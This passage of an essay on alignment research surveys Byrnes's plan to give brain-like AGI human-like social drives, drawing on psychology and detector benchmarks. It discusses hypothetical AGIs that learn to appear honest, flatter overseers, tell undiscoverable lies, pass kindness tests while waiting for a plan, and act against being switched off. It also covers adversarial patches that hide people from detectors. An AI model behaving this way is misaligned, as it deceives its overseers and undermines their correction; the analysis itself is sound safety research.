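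Byrnes also thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. A brain-like AGI constantly predicts what will happen next, and Hugh's next reaction depends on how the AGI comes across to him. Whether its statement was true may not matter until months later, if ever. One remedy would be to stop training after the AGI learns to please Hugh honestly and before it discovers deceit, but Byrnes doubts that sincere goodness would come first.

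People make the same mistake. *Social drives 2* attributes sugar-coating, sycophancy and taking undue credit to Approval Reward. It also gives two reasons why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies: the powerful choose companions who make them feel good, and those companions want important people's approval so much that even independent-minded ones may start to flatter. Byrnes has felt this pull when talking to famous people he admires. An AGI whose designers made Hugh extremely important to it would be in the flunky's position, and Hugh might enjoy its company too much to notice.

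Misreading an audience can have a similar effect without any deceit. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss of a video game. The adult watches, says he still doesn't care, and walks off, but the boy beams and thanks him. In Byrnes's account, the boy loves the game, so his brain links watching it with delight and attributes that delight to the adult. Children usually get better at reading an audience as they learn what others care about. An AGI that loved solving equations might believe it was delighting a room full of bored people, and it wouldn't find out otherwise without some drive to pay close attention to them.

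### Imagined audiences and pride

Thoughts alone can set off the circuit, so even when nobody is present, you can get a faint version of the approval reward by imagining how you would look to someone you admire. Byrnes thinks most people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without realising it. He noticed it in himself when someone important to him praised a blog post and he felt a strong urge to reread it. He concluded that he was imagining the other person reading and liking each paragraph.

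He thinks pride consists of these small rewards. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel proud in yours even when you are alone. The same process affects which of your wishes feel like your own. Suppose you like reading in bed and walking by yourself. If your friends admire walkers, you may call reading an addiction and use willpower to get outdoors. If they admire readers instead, you may blame the walk on your restlessness.

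Other researchers give pride a more specialised origin. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) describes pride, shame and guilt as adaptations for managing how much other people value us. Pride encourages achievements that make others value us more, and shame limits the damage when discreditable information gets out. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) treats pride as the emotional basis for gaining social rank and divides it into two facets.

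Byrnes agrees that pride has a lot to do with other people's opinions, but he describes it as a by-product of a more general circuit. If pride instead has its own mechanism, an engineer could copy the compassion circuit perfectly and still get an AGI that enjoyed praise but took no pride in behaving well in private.

An imagined audience can also be the wrong one. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and an AGI might similarly pick up its judge from fiction. One advantage is that the AGI can't bribe or drug a character who doesn't exist. But the character also can't tell the AGI that it has been misunderstood, as a real person could, so it will approve of anything the AGI expects it to approve of.

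### Manipulation or pride

Byrnes was undecided for a long time about whether Approval Reward would make a powerful AGI dangerous. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist thinks the desire for approval makes people behave well only because they are roughly equal in power and might get caught. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The pessimist cites Byrnes's own honesty as evidence. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could discover, so imagining being caught would no longer deter it.

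The optimist replies that approval also leads to pride, which works differently. Someone who wants to live up to a cartoon hero's standards doesn't try to brainwash the hero. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect him to dread the disagreements more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard.

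This reading of Byrnes's feelings is sensible, but it relies on introspection by one man who calls himself more neurotic than most. The pessimist can also reply that pride may need occasional contact with real people who could catch you out, since people tend to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for some 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had people around him who could judge him, so he is a poor model for an AGI that no one can check.

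*Social drives 2* compares the wish to behave well in secret to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't remove the anxiety at once, though it might fade over time. An AGI could tell thousands of undiscovered lies in an afternoon, and whether its shame faded would depend on whether its short-term predictor learned from each one. If only a real person's reaction could change the predictor, imagined disapproval would keep its force, even when the AGI was mistaken about what people disapproved of.

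Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up in the right way. He distinguishes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob becomes a connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud of being the sort of person they would admire.

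Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because the first tends to produce a status-seeker that would lie to Hugh. He would start with an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hopes these would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He would still want real people to give the AGI approval, partly because it should be sharing its insights with them, and he accepts that this brings some risk of sycophancy.

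The proposal depends on a process Byrnes can't yet fully explain. The eight-year-old's delight in an indifferent audience may come from the same mixing of one's own excitement with other people's that would make an AGI proud to share what it had learned. Byrnes once thought this mixing relied on a false belief that others share one's tastes, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which could last even in an AGI that knew others' tastes differed. He hasn't settled whether the mixing would work in a machine without human-like emotions.

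## Social drives with no object

A copying error could make an AGI's social drive attach to the wrong object, such as a cartoon character whose approval it craves. It could also leave the drive with no particular object, making it silent, unselective or delayed. A silent drive has its circuit in place, but nothing ever triggers it, as when a chick meets no suitable object to imprint on in time. An unselective drive attaches to anyone who comes along. A delayed drive does nothing at first, then attaches to whatever comes later.

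| | Silent drive | Unselective drive | Delayed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AGI behaves | Understands people, and is kind when kindness pays | Is warm to everyone at once, including a thief | Seems indifferent in the laboratory, then becomes devoted to someone after release |
| Record of the conspecific flag | Never goes up | Goes up for everyone | Stays blank for a long time, then starts |
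| A useful test | Offer it a costly chance to help someone who will never find out | Have its long-time carer and a stranger ask for incompatible things | Repeat the test for a silent drive over many months |

A silent drive could easily pass a code review. Suppose engineers copy the compassion circuit correctly, in its simplified form r = f · s · a · p, but their face detector is designed for brightness values from 0 to 1 and the camera sends values from 0 to 255. A reviewer tests the circuit by setting the flag f to 1 and making a friend unhappy, and the circuit returns the expected punishment of −0.24. In use, the detector never recognises a face, so f and the reward both stay at 0. The logs would look normal, because zero is also the correct output when nobody is there.

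To find the fault, the team would have to count how often the flag goes up when people are in the room. If a working detector caught 95 per cent of people, with independent errors, it would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 tries, so a few minutes of observation would show that the flag isn't going up. A delayed drive could produce the same record, and the team could distinguish the two only by waiting.

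The other factors in the formula can also turn off the drive. One suggestion in the comments on *Social drives 2* is that strangers start near zero on s, the scale from enemy to friend. If nothing ever moved anyone away from zero, the reward would be zero too, even with a perfect face detector.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

To test how a face detector develops without faces to look at, Yoichi Sugita raised infant Japanese macaques for 6, 12 or 24 months without letting them see a face, in an experiment published in 2008. Their human carers wore masks. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey.

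Each monkey then spent a month seeing faces of only one of the two species. Afterwards it could readily tell apart faces of that species but had great difficulty with those of the other. This is the pattern to expect from a delayed drive. The template apparently lasted for up to two years while the monkey saw no faces, and the species it saw first then determined which faces it learned to tell apart.

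Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues got a conflicting result in 2017. They raised three rhesus macaques with carers who wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed that these monkeys lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, but had patches for other categories, including hands. Normally raised monkeys looked mostly at the faces in photographs, while the face-deprived monkeys looked less at faces and more at hands. The researchers concluded that looking at faces isn't innate, and that monkeys learn to look at whatever matters in their surroundings, which then shapes the cortex.

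The two experiments differed in species and in the pictures they used. Sugita's monkeys chose between separate images, while Arcaro's saw scenes that contained both hands and faces. A weak preference for faces might show up in the first test but not the second. Arcaro's monkeys might also have been born with a preference that faded without use. Neither explanation is established, and both studies involved few animals.

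If Arcaro and colleagues are right, learning doesn't necessarily stop when a cue is missing. The masked carers used their hands to feed and play with the monkeys, so hands may have taken on some of the importance that faces usually have. An AGI that met people only through typed messages might similarly learn to attend to the chat window. But both experiments measured looking and recognition, so they can't show whether the monkeys cared about anyone.

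In 1966 Gene Sackett reported on rhesus monkeys that had lived alone from birth to nine months and had seen other monkeys only on colour slides. Pictures of infants and of threatening adults produced the strongest reactions. Between about 80 and 120 days of age, the threatening pictures often disturbed the monkeys, and they rarely touched the lever that displayed those pictures. They had never met a threatening monkey, so the reaction had apparently matured without social experience. Because such a circuit can take time to mature, an engineer who tested a faithful copy on its first day might wrongly conclude that it didn't work.

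### Children without a steady carer

Evidence about human attachment comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial that Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah set up in Romania in the early 2000s. It began with 136 children living in institutions, aged between about six months and two and a half years. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families and left the others in the usual care. Without random assignment, families might have chosen the friendliest children.

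At three and a half years, 49 per cent of the foster group had a secure attachment to their main carer, compared with 18 per cent of the usual-care group and 65 per cent of children who had always lived with their families. Children who moved to foster homes before the age of two did better than those who moved later. Many of the children had therefore kept the capacity for attachment until a suitable person arrived. This resembles a delayed drive, although most of the children had probably had some earlier relationship with a carer.

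In another of the project's tests, an unfamiliar adult came to the door when the children were four and a half and invited them to leave with her. About 24 per cent of those with a history of institutional care went, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. Foster care greatly reduced signs of emotional withdrawal but had a smaller effect on indiscriminate friendliness. Some children therefore became attached to a foster parent but still approached strangers freely. Forming an attachment and being wary of strangers seem to be partly separate abilities.

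These children had experienced some faces, voices and human touch, but had no consistent person to provide them. In the London residential nurseries that Barbara Tizard studied in the 1970s, children had about 50 carers by around age four.

The toy rule for short-term predictors suggests how so many carers could make a drive unselective. Suppose a child starts with no social associations, and every carer provides equal comfort, which the rule labels 1. At each encounter the child learns about both "person" and that particular carer, and the two values share the prediction error. With N carers who appear equally often, the values settle at about

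person = N / (N + 1), each carer = 1 / (N + 1)

With one carer, "person" and the carer each have a value of 0.5, so a stranger produces half the carer's effect. With 50 carers, "person" reaches 0.98 and each carer 0.02, so a stranger produces 98 per cent of a carer's effect. In a family, the child would also meet strangers who provided no comfort, which would lower the value for "person" and raise the value for the parent.

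Institutional life deprives children of much more than a steady carer, including conversation and play, so the trial can't confirm this explanation. But the rule raises a problem for an AGI that talks to thousands of customers, even if its detectors work perfectly, because it might never learn that any one of them mattered more than the rest. Designers who wanted it to care about people impartially might welcome this, but the AGI might also trust a con man as much as its supervisor.

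In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says he generally prefers to explain differences in adult personality by the strengths of innate drives. He bases this mainly on heritability studies and mostly has in mind people in the same culture. Such studies seldom include childhoods as deprived as those in Bucharest. An AGI's training could differ even more from an ordinary childhood, so its designers shouldn't assume that the right drives would make up for the difference.

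### Williams syndrome

Children can approach strangers freely without any history of neglect. Williams syndrome results from the loss of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome usually have some intellectual disability and are often strikingly friendly. In 1999 Ursula Bellugi and colleagues found that people with the syndrome rated unfamiliar faces as more approachable than other people did.

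In a 2010 experiment, Helen Dodd and colleagues watched ten preschool children with Williams syndrome during a play session with a stranger, who covered her face for part of the time. The children were more willing to engage with her than typically developing children matched for age or mental ability, even when they couldn't see her face. This counts against the explanation that their face detectors are too sensitive. Her voice and movements may have been enough to trigger the drive.

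The cause could instead be a weaker fear of people. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned adults with Williams syndrome and found that the amygdala responded less than usual to threatening faces but more than usual to threatening scenes. Their fear response worked, but seemed less closely connected to people. If an AGI approached everyone for a similar reason, adjusting its face detector might have no effect, because it would lack whatever normally holds people back.

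Williams syndrome is only a partial model of an unselective drive. Children with the syndrome become attached to their parents, and later studies found that adults with it can judge unhappy or angry faces as less approachable than smiling ones. Wanting to approach people also differs from wanting them to be happy. An AGI might greet everyone eagerly because it found company rewarding, while its Sympathy Reward remained inactive.

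### Growing up without sight or hearing

If the social drives depended on seeing faces or meeting someone's gaze, people born blind should not show them. Selma Fraiberg, who followed ten blind babies in the 1960s and 1970s, found that they became attached to their parents. They smiled at a parent's voice, though less reliably than sighted babies smile at a face. Bouncing, tickling and similar play made them smile more reliably than a voice did. Her team helped the parents interpret their babies' hand movements, so these children had more support than most.

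In 2009, Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned the brains of blind and sighted adults as they listened to short stories. Some stories were about a person's beliefs, and others were about physical representations, such as photographs. Thinking about beliefs activated the same brain regions in both groups, even when the belief came from something a character had seen. The blind participants had developed the usual brain organisation for understanding other minds without ever seeing another person.

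That finding is strong evidence that understanding people doesn't require vision, but it provides little evidence about whether caring about them does. Fraiberg's research on babies is more relevant to caring, although she studied far fewer people in less controlled conditions.

Blindness can still delay social development. Blind children tend to pass tests of understanding false beliefs later than sighted children do. Peter Hobson and Anthony Lee followed nine blind children who had met the criteria for autism, and reported in 2010 that only one still met them some eight years later, while all seven sighted children in the comparison group did. Blind children may need longer to get enough experience through their other senses. If so, an AGI with fewer senses might seem permanently indifferent to people when its social development was only delayed.

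Children born both deaf and blind have only two of the four kinds of cue that can raise the conspecific flag in Byrnes's account: touch and smell. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed a few such children in the 1960s and 1970s. They smiled, laughed, cried, and distinguished familiar people from strangers by touch and smell. Some turned to familiar people for contact and pushed strangers away. These are case observations rather than an experiment, but they suggest that touch and smell can give a social drive its object without sight or hearing. Helen Keller's case is weaker evidence because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

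### How many triggers can be missing

Nobody knows how many triggers a human social drive needs, and a simple count may be the wrong measure. Suppose that each sense, independently, triggers the flag in 30 per cent of encounters with a person. With k working senses, the flag goes up in

p = 1 − 0.7ᵏ

of encounters, and under the toy rule the value for "person" settles near p. Four senses give 0.76, three give 0.66, two give 0.51 and one gives 0.30. If the thought of a person can set off the reaction only when its value is above 0.5, the drive can lose two senses and still work when nobody is present. Losing a third would leave it dependent on direct contact. If each sense triggered the flag in 60 per cent of encounters, one would be enough.

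Brain-like AGI might fall below the human threshold in a way that we can't detect by studying people. A robot with a camera and microphone would have the sight and hearing that deafblind children lack, but it would not have their touch and smell. No group of people has grown up with sight and hearing but without any bodily contact, so there is no human evidence that sight and hearing can replace touch and smell. Harlow's infant monkeys preferred a soft surrogate mother to a wire one that gave milk, which is a reason not to assume that they can.

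In 2011 India Morrison and colleagues studied ten Swedish carriers of a mutation that reduces the number of thin nerve fibres, including the C-tactile fibres that respond to stroking. The carriers found slow stroking less pleasant than other people did. Their ratings of touch they watched others receive followed a similar pattern, which suggests that people judge another's pleasure partly by their own. The carriers still had other kinds of touch, and the study did not find that they were indifferent to people.

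People who can't feel pain provide a test of Byrnes's concept finder, which learns to recognise feelings from the agent's own body. If it had only that source, these people should be unable to respond to anyone else's pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 such people in 2006. The participants tended to underestimate the pain in verbal descriptions of injuries, but judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. They had other unpleasant feelings to learn from, and a broad concept of displeasure may be enough to recognise pain in others. A machine with no unpleasant states would be a more extreme case.

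An AGI without an infancy would lack both the sensory cues and the months of dependence on carers that a baby has. That dependence gives carers many chances to become the baby's friends in the way Byrnes suggests, by feeding it when it is hungry. An AGI that started with a full battery and needed nothing might detect every person it met and still have no reason to count any of them as a friend. Its social drive would be inactive because s, rather than f, was zero. Engineers could avoid this problem by fixing s as positive, but that has disadvantages when someone is a bully.

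### What sociopathy can show

Byrnes thinks the closest human example of missing social drives is a common type of sociopath. In *Social drives 2*, he offers what he calls a simple theory: these people have unusually low physiological arousal, and because arousal multiplies the output of the compassion circuit, their Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are very weak. Hunger and most other innate drives don't depend on arousal, so they keep their normal strength.

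Byrnes uses the theory to explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards frequent appeals for pity as a warning sign of sociopathy. Pity can be useful, but most people also want others to admire them, which makes looking pitiful unpleasant. Someone with almost no Approval Reward can use pity whenever it works. In a note added in May 2026, Byrnes extends the idea to self-image. Some sociopaths apparently lack a strong sense of self, which he would expect if most people build theirs by constantly imagining how they look to others.

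In the toy formula, such a person's drive is weak but not absent. If a friend's distress normally produces a reward of −0.24 at an arousal of 0.5, it produces −0.024 at an arousal of 0.05. An engineer could restore the usual strength by multiplying the output by ten, but this would not help an AGI whose flag was never set. Sociopathy is therefore a better guide to how an agent with little sympathy behaves than to what happens when a detector fails.

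The evidence for low arousal is only partly relevant to Byrnes's circuit. A 2004 meta-analysis by Jame Ortiz and Adrian Raine found that antisocial children have lower resting heart rates on average, but the circuit depends on brief jumps in arousal when someone notices a person, which resting heart rate doesn't measure. Antisocial behaviour also has many causes. Byrnes divides people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder into those with low arousal and those with what is basically an anger disorder, and says he has low confidence in his views on the subject.

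A 2013 brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues suggests another possibility. They showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people videos of hands touching each other in loving, painful or rejecting ways. While simply watching, the offenders had less activity than the others in regions involved in feeling such touches themselves. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to empathise. The offenders seemed to have at least part of the brain mechanisms for empathy but to use them less spontaneously. This would be closer to a silent drive, although brain activity during a video doesn't show that they cared about the people in it.

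Weak social drives also don't easily explain cruelty. They would make someone get less pleasure from kindness, but some people with psychopathic traits also enjoy treating others badly. Byrnes suspects that some of them hurt people to relieve boredom, which he also attributes to low arousal. An AGI wouldn't necessarily have that kind of boredom, so it might have little in common with a sociopath besides indifference.

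A lack of visible concern can come from strong feelings. Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone might pick up one piece but would walk away from a dumpster's worth. People who find others' distress overwhelming may therefore shut it out, and look much like people who feel nothing. With an AGI, engineers could tell these two cases apart by checking whether its reward dropped just before it looked away.

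### Why Byrnes fears indifference more than malice

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which researchers have already built a powerful brain-like AGI. Byrnes calls it a "ruthless sociopath AI", meaning that it pursues its reward with callous indifference to human welfare, though not necessarily hatred, and lies and covers its tracks when that helps.

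The compassion circuit shows why a missing trigger is more likely to produce indifference than malice. An enemy's pain, like a friend's, has an effect only while the flag is active. The same applies to the desire to be feared, for which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a similar circuit that rewards signs of fear or submission in others. A failure to detect people would therefore disable cruelty along with compassion. An AGI would become malicious only if engineers got the trigger right and then made another mistake, such as reversing the sign.

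Suppose an indifferent AGI's only strong drive is a reward for solving equations, and it could solve more by taking a hospital's electricity. It would know that patients would die, but this would affect its decision only if their deaths made electricity harder to get or made someone more likely to switch the AGI off. Unlike a malicious AGI, it would have no reason to seek the patients out, and would harm them only because they used something it needed.

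Fear of being caught wouldn't make such an AGI safe. Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a ruthless, risk-averse AGI would wait until it had a really good plan. Until then it might help people, apologise for mistakes and pass every test of kindness it recognised. Observers might notice a hostile AGI's interest in hurting people, but an indifferent one would show no such interest. The engineers' best evidence would be a record showing that the detector's flag had never been activated.

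## Engineered detectors in place of copied ones

Most of the failures described so far begin with engineers copying a human detector badly, but engineers may not need to copy one at all. Software that finds faces and speech already exists, and someone who can write a good face detector has little reason to reproduce a crude one built around three dark blobs. If so, even if the third premise is true and any copy will be inexact, the errors might do little harm.

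### The 2026 proposal

The idea of programming social instincts predates Byrnes's series. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposed building in face recognition, eye contact and attention to caregivers, and described an "artificial hypothalamus" that training would not change. Byrnes's plan, as summarised in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), is instead to reverse-engineer the human drives, make "some edits" and install the result.

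Byrnes described some of those edits in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He would replace the innate detectors with ones that ordinary machine learning can produce, tuned to people rather than animals. He is sure that adequate speech detectors already exist. Another classifier would pick out the particular people whose approval the AGI should want. He remarks that parents have no such control when their teenagers start to admire the wrong people. The friend-or-enemy setting, s in the toy formula, would always be positive.

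The steps in between would stay close to the brain's. A detector would still have to draw the AGI's attention to a person, and the AGI would have to think about that person's feelings at that moment. Byrnes says he can't think of any other plausible way to arrange this. He would also make it somewhat rewarding to pay attention to people. The proposal therefore replaces the parts of the mechanism that are easiest to engineer and keeps the gates and learning rates, which nobody has located in the brain.

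### Three ways to label feelings

A better face detector shows the AGI where a person is, but not how that person feels. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) illustrates why that isn't enough. Its simple simulated agents had to keep their own internal states in balance and could share food. Perceiving a partner's need did not lead an agent to share. Agents shared reliably only when their partner's state affected their own. The researchers gave each agent direct access to its partner's state, but nobody can give an AGI that kind of access to a human's state.

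An AGI would need concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function can read. Byrnes considers three ways to get them.

One option is to copy the biology. The AGI would have human-like emotions, learn concepts for them, and label those concepts with a copy of the concept finder. Its own states would supply the labels. Engineers could then use what they know about people to guess what might go wrong, but they would first have to build the emotions.

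Another approach is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The AGI would watch many videos and form concepts of emotions, because these help it predict what people do next. Programmers would then look for those concepts inside the model and label them. Byrnes currently leans towards this approach, although it faces the dilemma of whether to keep updating the labels as the AGI's ideas change.

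Another weakness of interpretability comes from how programmers would choose their examples. Suppose viewers mark 1,000 clips as showing someone pleased, but 100 of those people are only smiling politely. The concept "smiling" fits all 1,000 clips, while "pleased" fits 900. A search for the best match would return "smiling", and the AGI would learn to care about smiles.

The last option is to build the concepts by hand, as evolutionary psychologists think the genome does. Byrnes guesses that this is "kinda incoherent". Listing emotions is easy, but each one has to connect with sights, sounds and situations. An entry for embarrassment is useless until it is linked to situations such as forgetting the bride's name in a wedding speech, and Byrnes thinks the AGI would have to learn such links anyway.

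All three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of how human emotions and moods work. Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon, and isn't sure whether existing partial knowledge would be enough. Labels alone would also not be enough if pride requires human-like emotions, a question he leaves open.

### Leaving out spite

Keeping s positive removes the rewards for provoking enemies and for seeing them suffer. Byrnes isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could care about the victim and work out that stopping the bully would help.

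But this AGI would count the bully as a friend too. Suppose three boys torment a fourth. On the pleasure scale, each of the three is at 0.4 and the fourth is at −0.9. If s and the arousal a are the same for everyone, the total is 3 × 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.3, so sympathy alone would reward the AGI for letting them continue. An AGI that looked ahead might also count the victim's misery the next day, and Approval Reward might make it ashamed to stand by.

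Byrnes worries that an AGI that never felt spite might not recognise it in others. If Zoe gloated over a rival's ruin, the AGI's concept finder might match her feeling to ordinary delight, and the AGI might try to give her more of it. He thinks leaving out any other major emotion could cause similar trouble. He suggests avoiding the problem by giving the AGI a little spite during training or by getting labels from another source, such as interpretability.

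Under the toy rule, spite during training could be enough to produce a lasting label. Once the AGI no longer felt spite, the concept finder would have nothing to relearn, so the old label would remain. With a faulty gate, the finder would also learn while the AGI was thinking about Zoe's spite, and the label would fade. There is also a risk that an AGI with real spite would form goals during training that outlasted the feeling.

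### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

Engineered detectors already seem better than people at ignoring things that merely look like faces. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) presents 5,000 images of objects in which people see faces. A leading detector trained on human faces did poorly at finding these faces, even with a lower threshold. Further training on animal faces helped it find many more and closed roughly half of the gap with human viewers. Tuning an AGI's detectors to people rather than animals might therefore also stop the AGI from caring about a stain that seems to have two eyes and a mouth.

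That advantage depends on the training. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) cites Gupta and Dobs, who found that networks trained both to identify faces and to sort objects can come to detect illusory faces much as people do.

Engineered detectors also miss people. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested YOLOv8, a popular program that draws boxes around objects in images. It found 64.3 per cent of the people in 2,693 ordinary photographs, but an average of 29.1 per cent across six collections of less familiar images, with a low of 9.5 per cent in the tattoo collection.

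The second figure is a poor measure of how often the program would miss a real person, because five of the six collections consist of cartoons, sketches, paintings, tattoos, and crafts and toys. The benchmark counts the figures in them as people, but designers would not want an AGI to feel sympathy for a tattoo. In the sixth collection, which shows rain, snow and fog, YOLOv8 found 66.1 per cent of the people, slightly more than in ordinary photographs. The more worrying result is that it missed over a third of the people in those ordinary photographs.

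Zimmermann and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts when YOLOv8 will miss someone. It compares the activity inside YOLOv8 with another vision model's description of the same image, and warns when the two disagree. In the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the figure is about 85 per cent for unfamiliar images as well, but their results for those images average only 34.2 per cent. An AGI could use such a monitor to stop its short-term predictor from learning from doubtful images, but the monitor would be least reliable on unfamiliar images, where the AGI would need it most.

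Speech detectors have similar trouble. According to *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), the Silero detector recognised 96 per cent of the speech in one collection of recordings and 82 per cent in another. It also fired during about 8 per cent of background sound with no added speech. If someone in a house is talking 10 per cent of the time, a detector that catches 96 per cent of speech and fires during 8 per cent of everything else will be right about 57 per cent of the times it fires. *Window Size Matters* (2026) found that the main weakness of TEN, another speech detector, was babble, the sound of many people talking at once.

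A larger model may not solve this. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that find landmines in images and found that their ranking changed under new conditions and that larger models were not consistently better. Landmines are very different from faces, but if engineers chose the face detector that did best in their own laboratory, it too could do worse than the alternatives under new conditions.

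These errors do the most harm when they keep affecting the same people, such as people whose speech is slurred by illness, because the AGI may learn to treat those people as exceptions.

### Deliberate manipulation

People can also design images to defeat a detector. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven models on photographs that each contained one person. For each model, they used optimisation to design a square patch to hide a person from it, then digitally pasted the patch onto the middle of the person in each photograph. They counted only photographs in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square, to exclude cases where simply covering the person's chest was enough to prevent detection.

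The patches defeated between 9.2 and 78.3 per cent of these detections, depending on the model. Some models usually failed by reporting that no one was there. Others drew a box in the wrong place with high confidence, which other software could not recognise as an error. One of these, Qwen3-VL-2B, failed in 20.1 per cent of cases and drew a box every time.

If the detector misses a person, the AGI's conspecific flag stays off and the person gets no sympathy. If it draws a box in the wrong place, the flag turns on, but the AGI's attention goes to something else, which may get the label meant for the person.

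The attack is hard to carry out, because the researchers had full access to each model, which an outside attacker lacks, and they never printed a patch. Some people in their photographs wore shirts designed to fool older detectors, but the shirts had no effect on the newer ones. An AGI that could read its own code, however, would have full access to its detector. If it wanted the detector to fire, it could use the same kind of optimisation to find a pattern that activated it more strongly than any person does.

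### Who counts as a person

Engineers measure a detector's accuracy by how often it agrees with human-written labels. If the labels count a cartoon as a person, a perfectly accurate detector will set c to 1 for cartoons. A more accurate detector makes the AGI follow the labellers' definition more closely, so a bad definition does more damage.

*ClusterVAD* (2026) explains that what counts as non-speech in a dataset depends on its intended use. Labels for speech recognition usually treat the pauses within one speaker's turn as speech, while labels for identifying who spoke when may split the turn at any pause of 200 milliseconds or more. An AGI with a detector trained on the first kind of label would keep registering Zoe while she hesitated, but with a detector trained on the second, it could stop registering her whenever she paused to think.

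*Robust Speech Activity Detection in the Presence of Singing Voice* (2025) describes a test in which a detector has to pick out speech from singing and babble. The researchers removed "melodic" and "vegetative" vocal sounds from the speech recordings because these contain no speech. That suits the test, but an AGI that relied on such a detector could miss someone crying or groaning.

In Byrnes's plan, the AGI is supposed to learn sympathy from YouTube, so its detector has to accept a person on a screen. It would probably also accept an actor pretending to be in pain or a computer-generated presenter. Designers could add a test for synthetic voices, but *AUDDT* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a fake-speech detector fell nearly to chance on recordings made outside a studio. Such a detector may also reject real people whose voices have passed through noise-removal software. If the designers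 chose Hugh as the person whose approval matters, a good imitation of him might be enough to win the AGI over.

Some cases have no settled answer for a detector to match. Byrnes hopes people will someday be able to upload their minds to computers if they want to. An uploaded person might have no face or voice, so the AGI would feel sympathy for them only if its learned concept of a person included them.

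One clear advantage of engineered detectors is that people can read the labels, argue about them and change them before retraining the AGI. Nobody can do that with a circuit in the hypothalamus whose purpose is still unknown. Precision can therefore remove some errors of template and threshold, and it turns much of the remaining error into an open disagreement about who should count.

### How exact a copy could become

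Better maps of the brain would also weaken the third premise. In the talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes points out that many papers study how reward signals change a learner, while far fewer examine exactly what the brain's reward function is. He would like more work on the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that underlie social instincts.

Biologists have made a good start on listing the cells. In 2018 Jeffrey Moffitt and colleagues mapped the preoptic region of the mouse hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find the conspecific flag. They distinguished about 70 kinds of neuron and identified some that were active during parenting, mating or fighting. In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published a map of the human hypothalamus based on more than 400,000 cells. These maps show which kinds of cell exist and where they are, but not how they connect.

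Wiring diagrams show how neurons connect. Researchers completed one for an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but diagrams for mammals covered a much smaller share of the brain. One published the same year covered about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Both samples came from the cortex, which in Byrnes's theory belongs to the Learning Subsystem and contains none of the innate detectors.

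In July 2026 Byrnes still said that a complete human wiring diagram might one day make a full model of human emotions possible, after a great deal of work to interpret it. But the diagram would leave out some of what is needed to copy a detector. For example, the hormone T3 helps to open a chick's sensitive period, and a wiring diagram wouldn't show how much T3 the brain contains on the first day. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't predict everything the worm does.

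### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Even with better detectors and better maps, the AGI may still end up with a slightly odd concept of a person. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think this need not be fatal. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives that will prove catastrophic in more powerful ones. Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whatever they aim at, so the term covers even a machine that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips.

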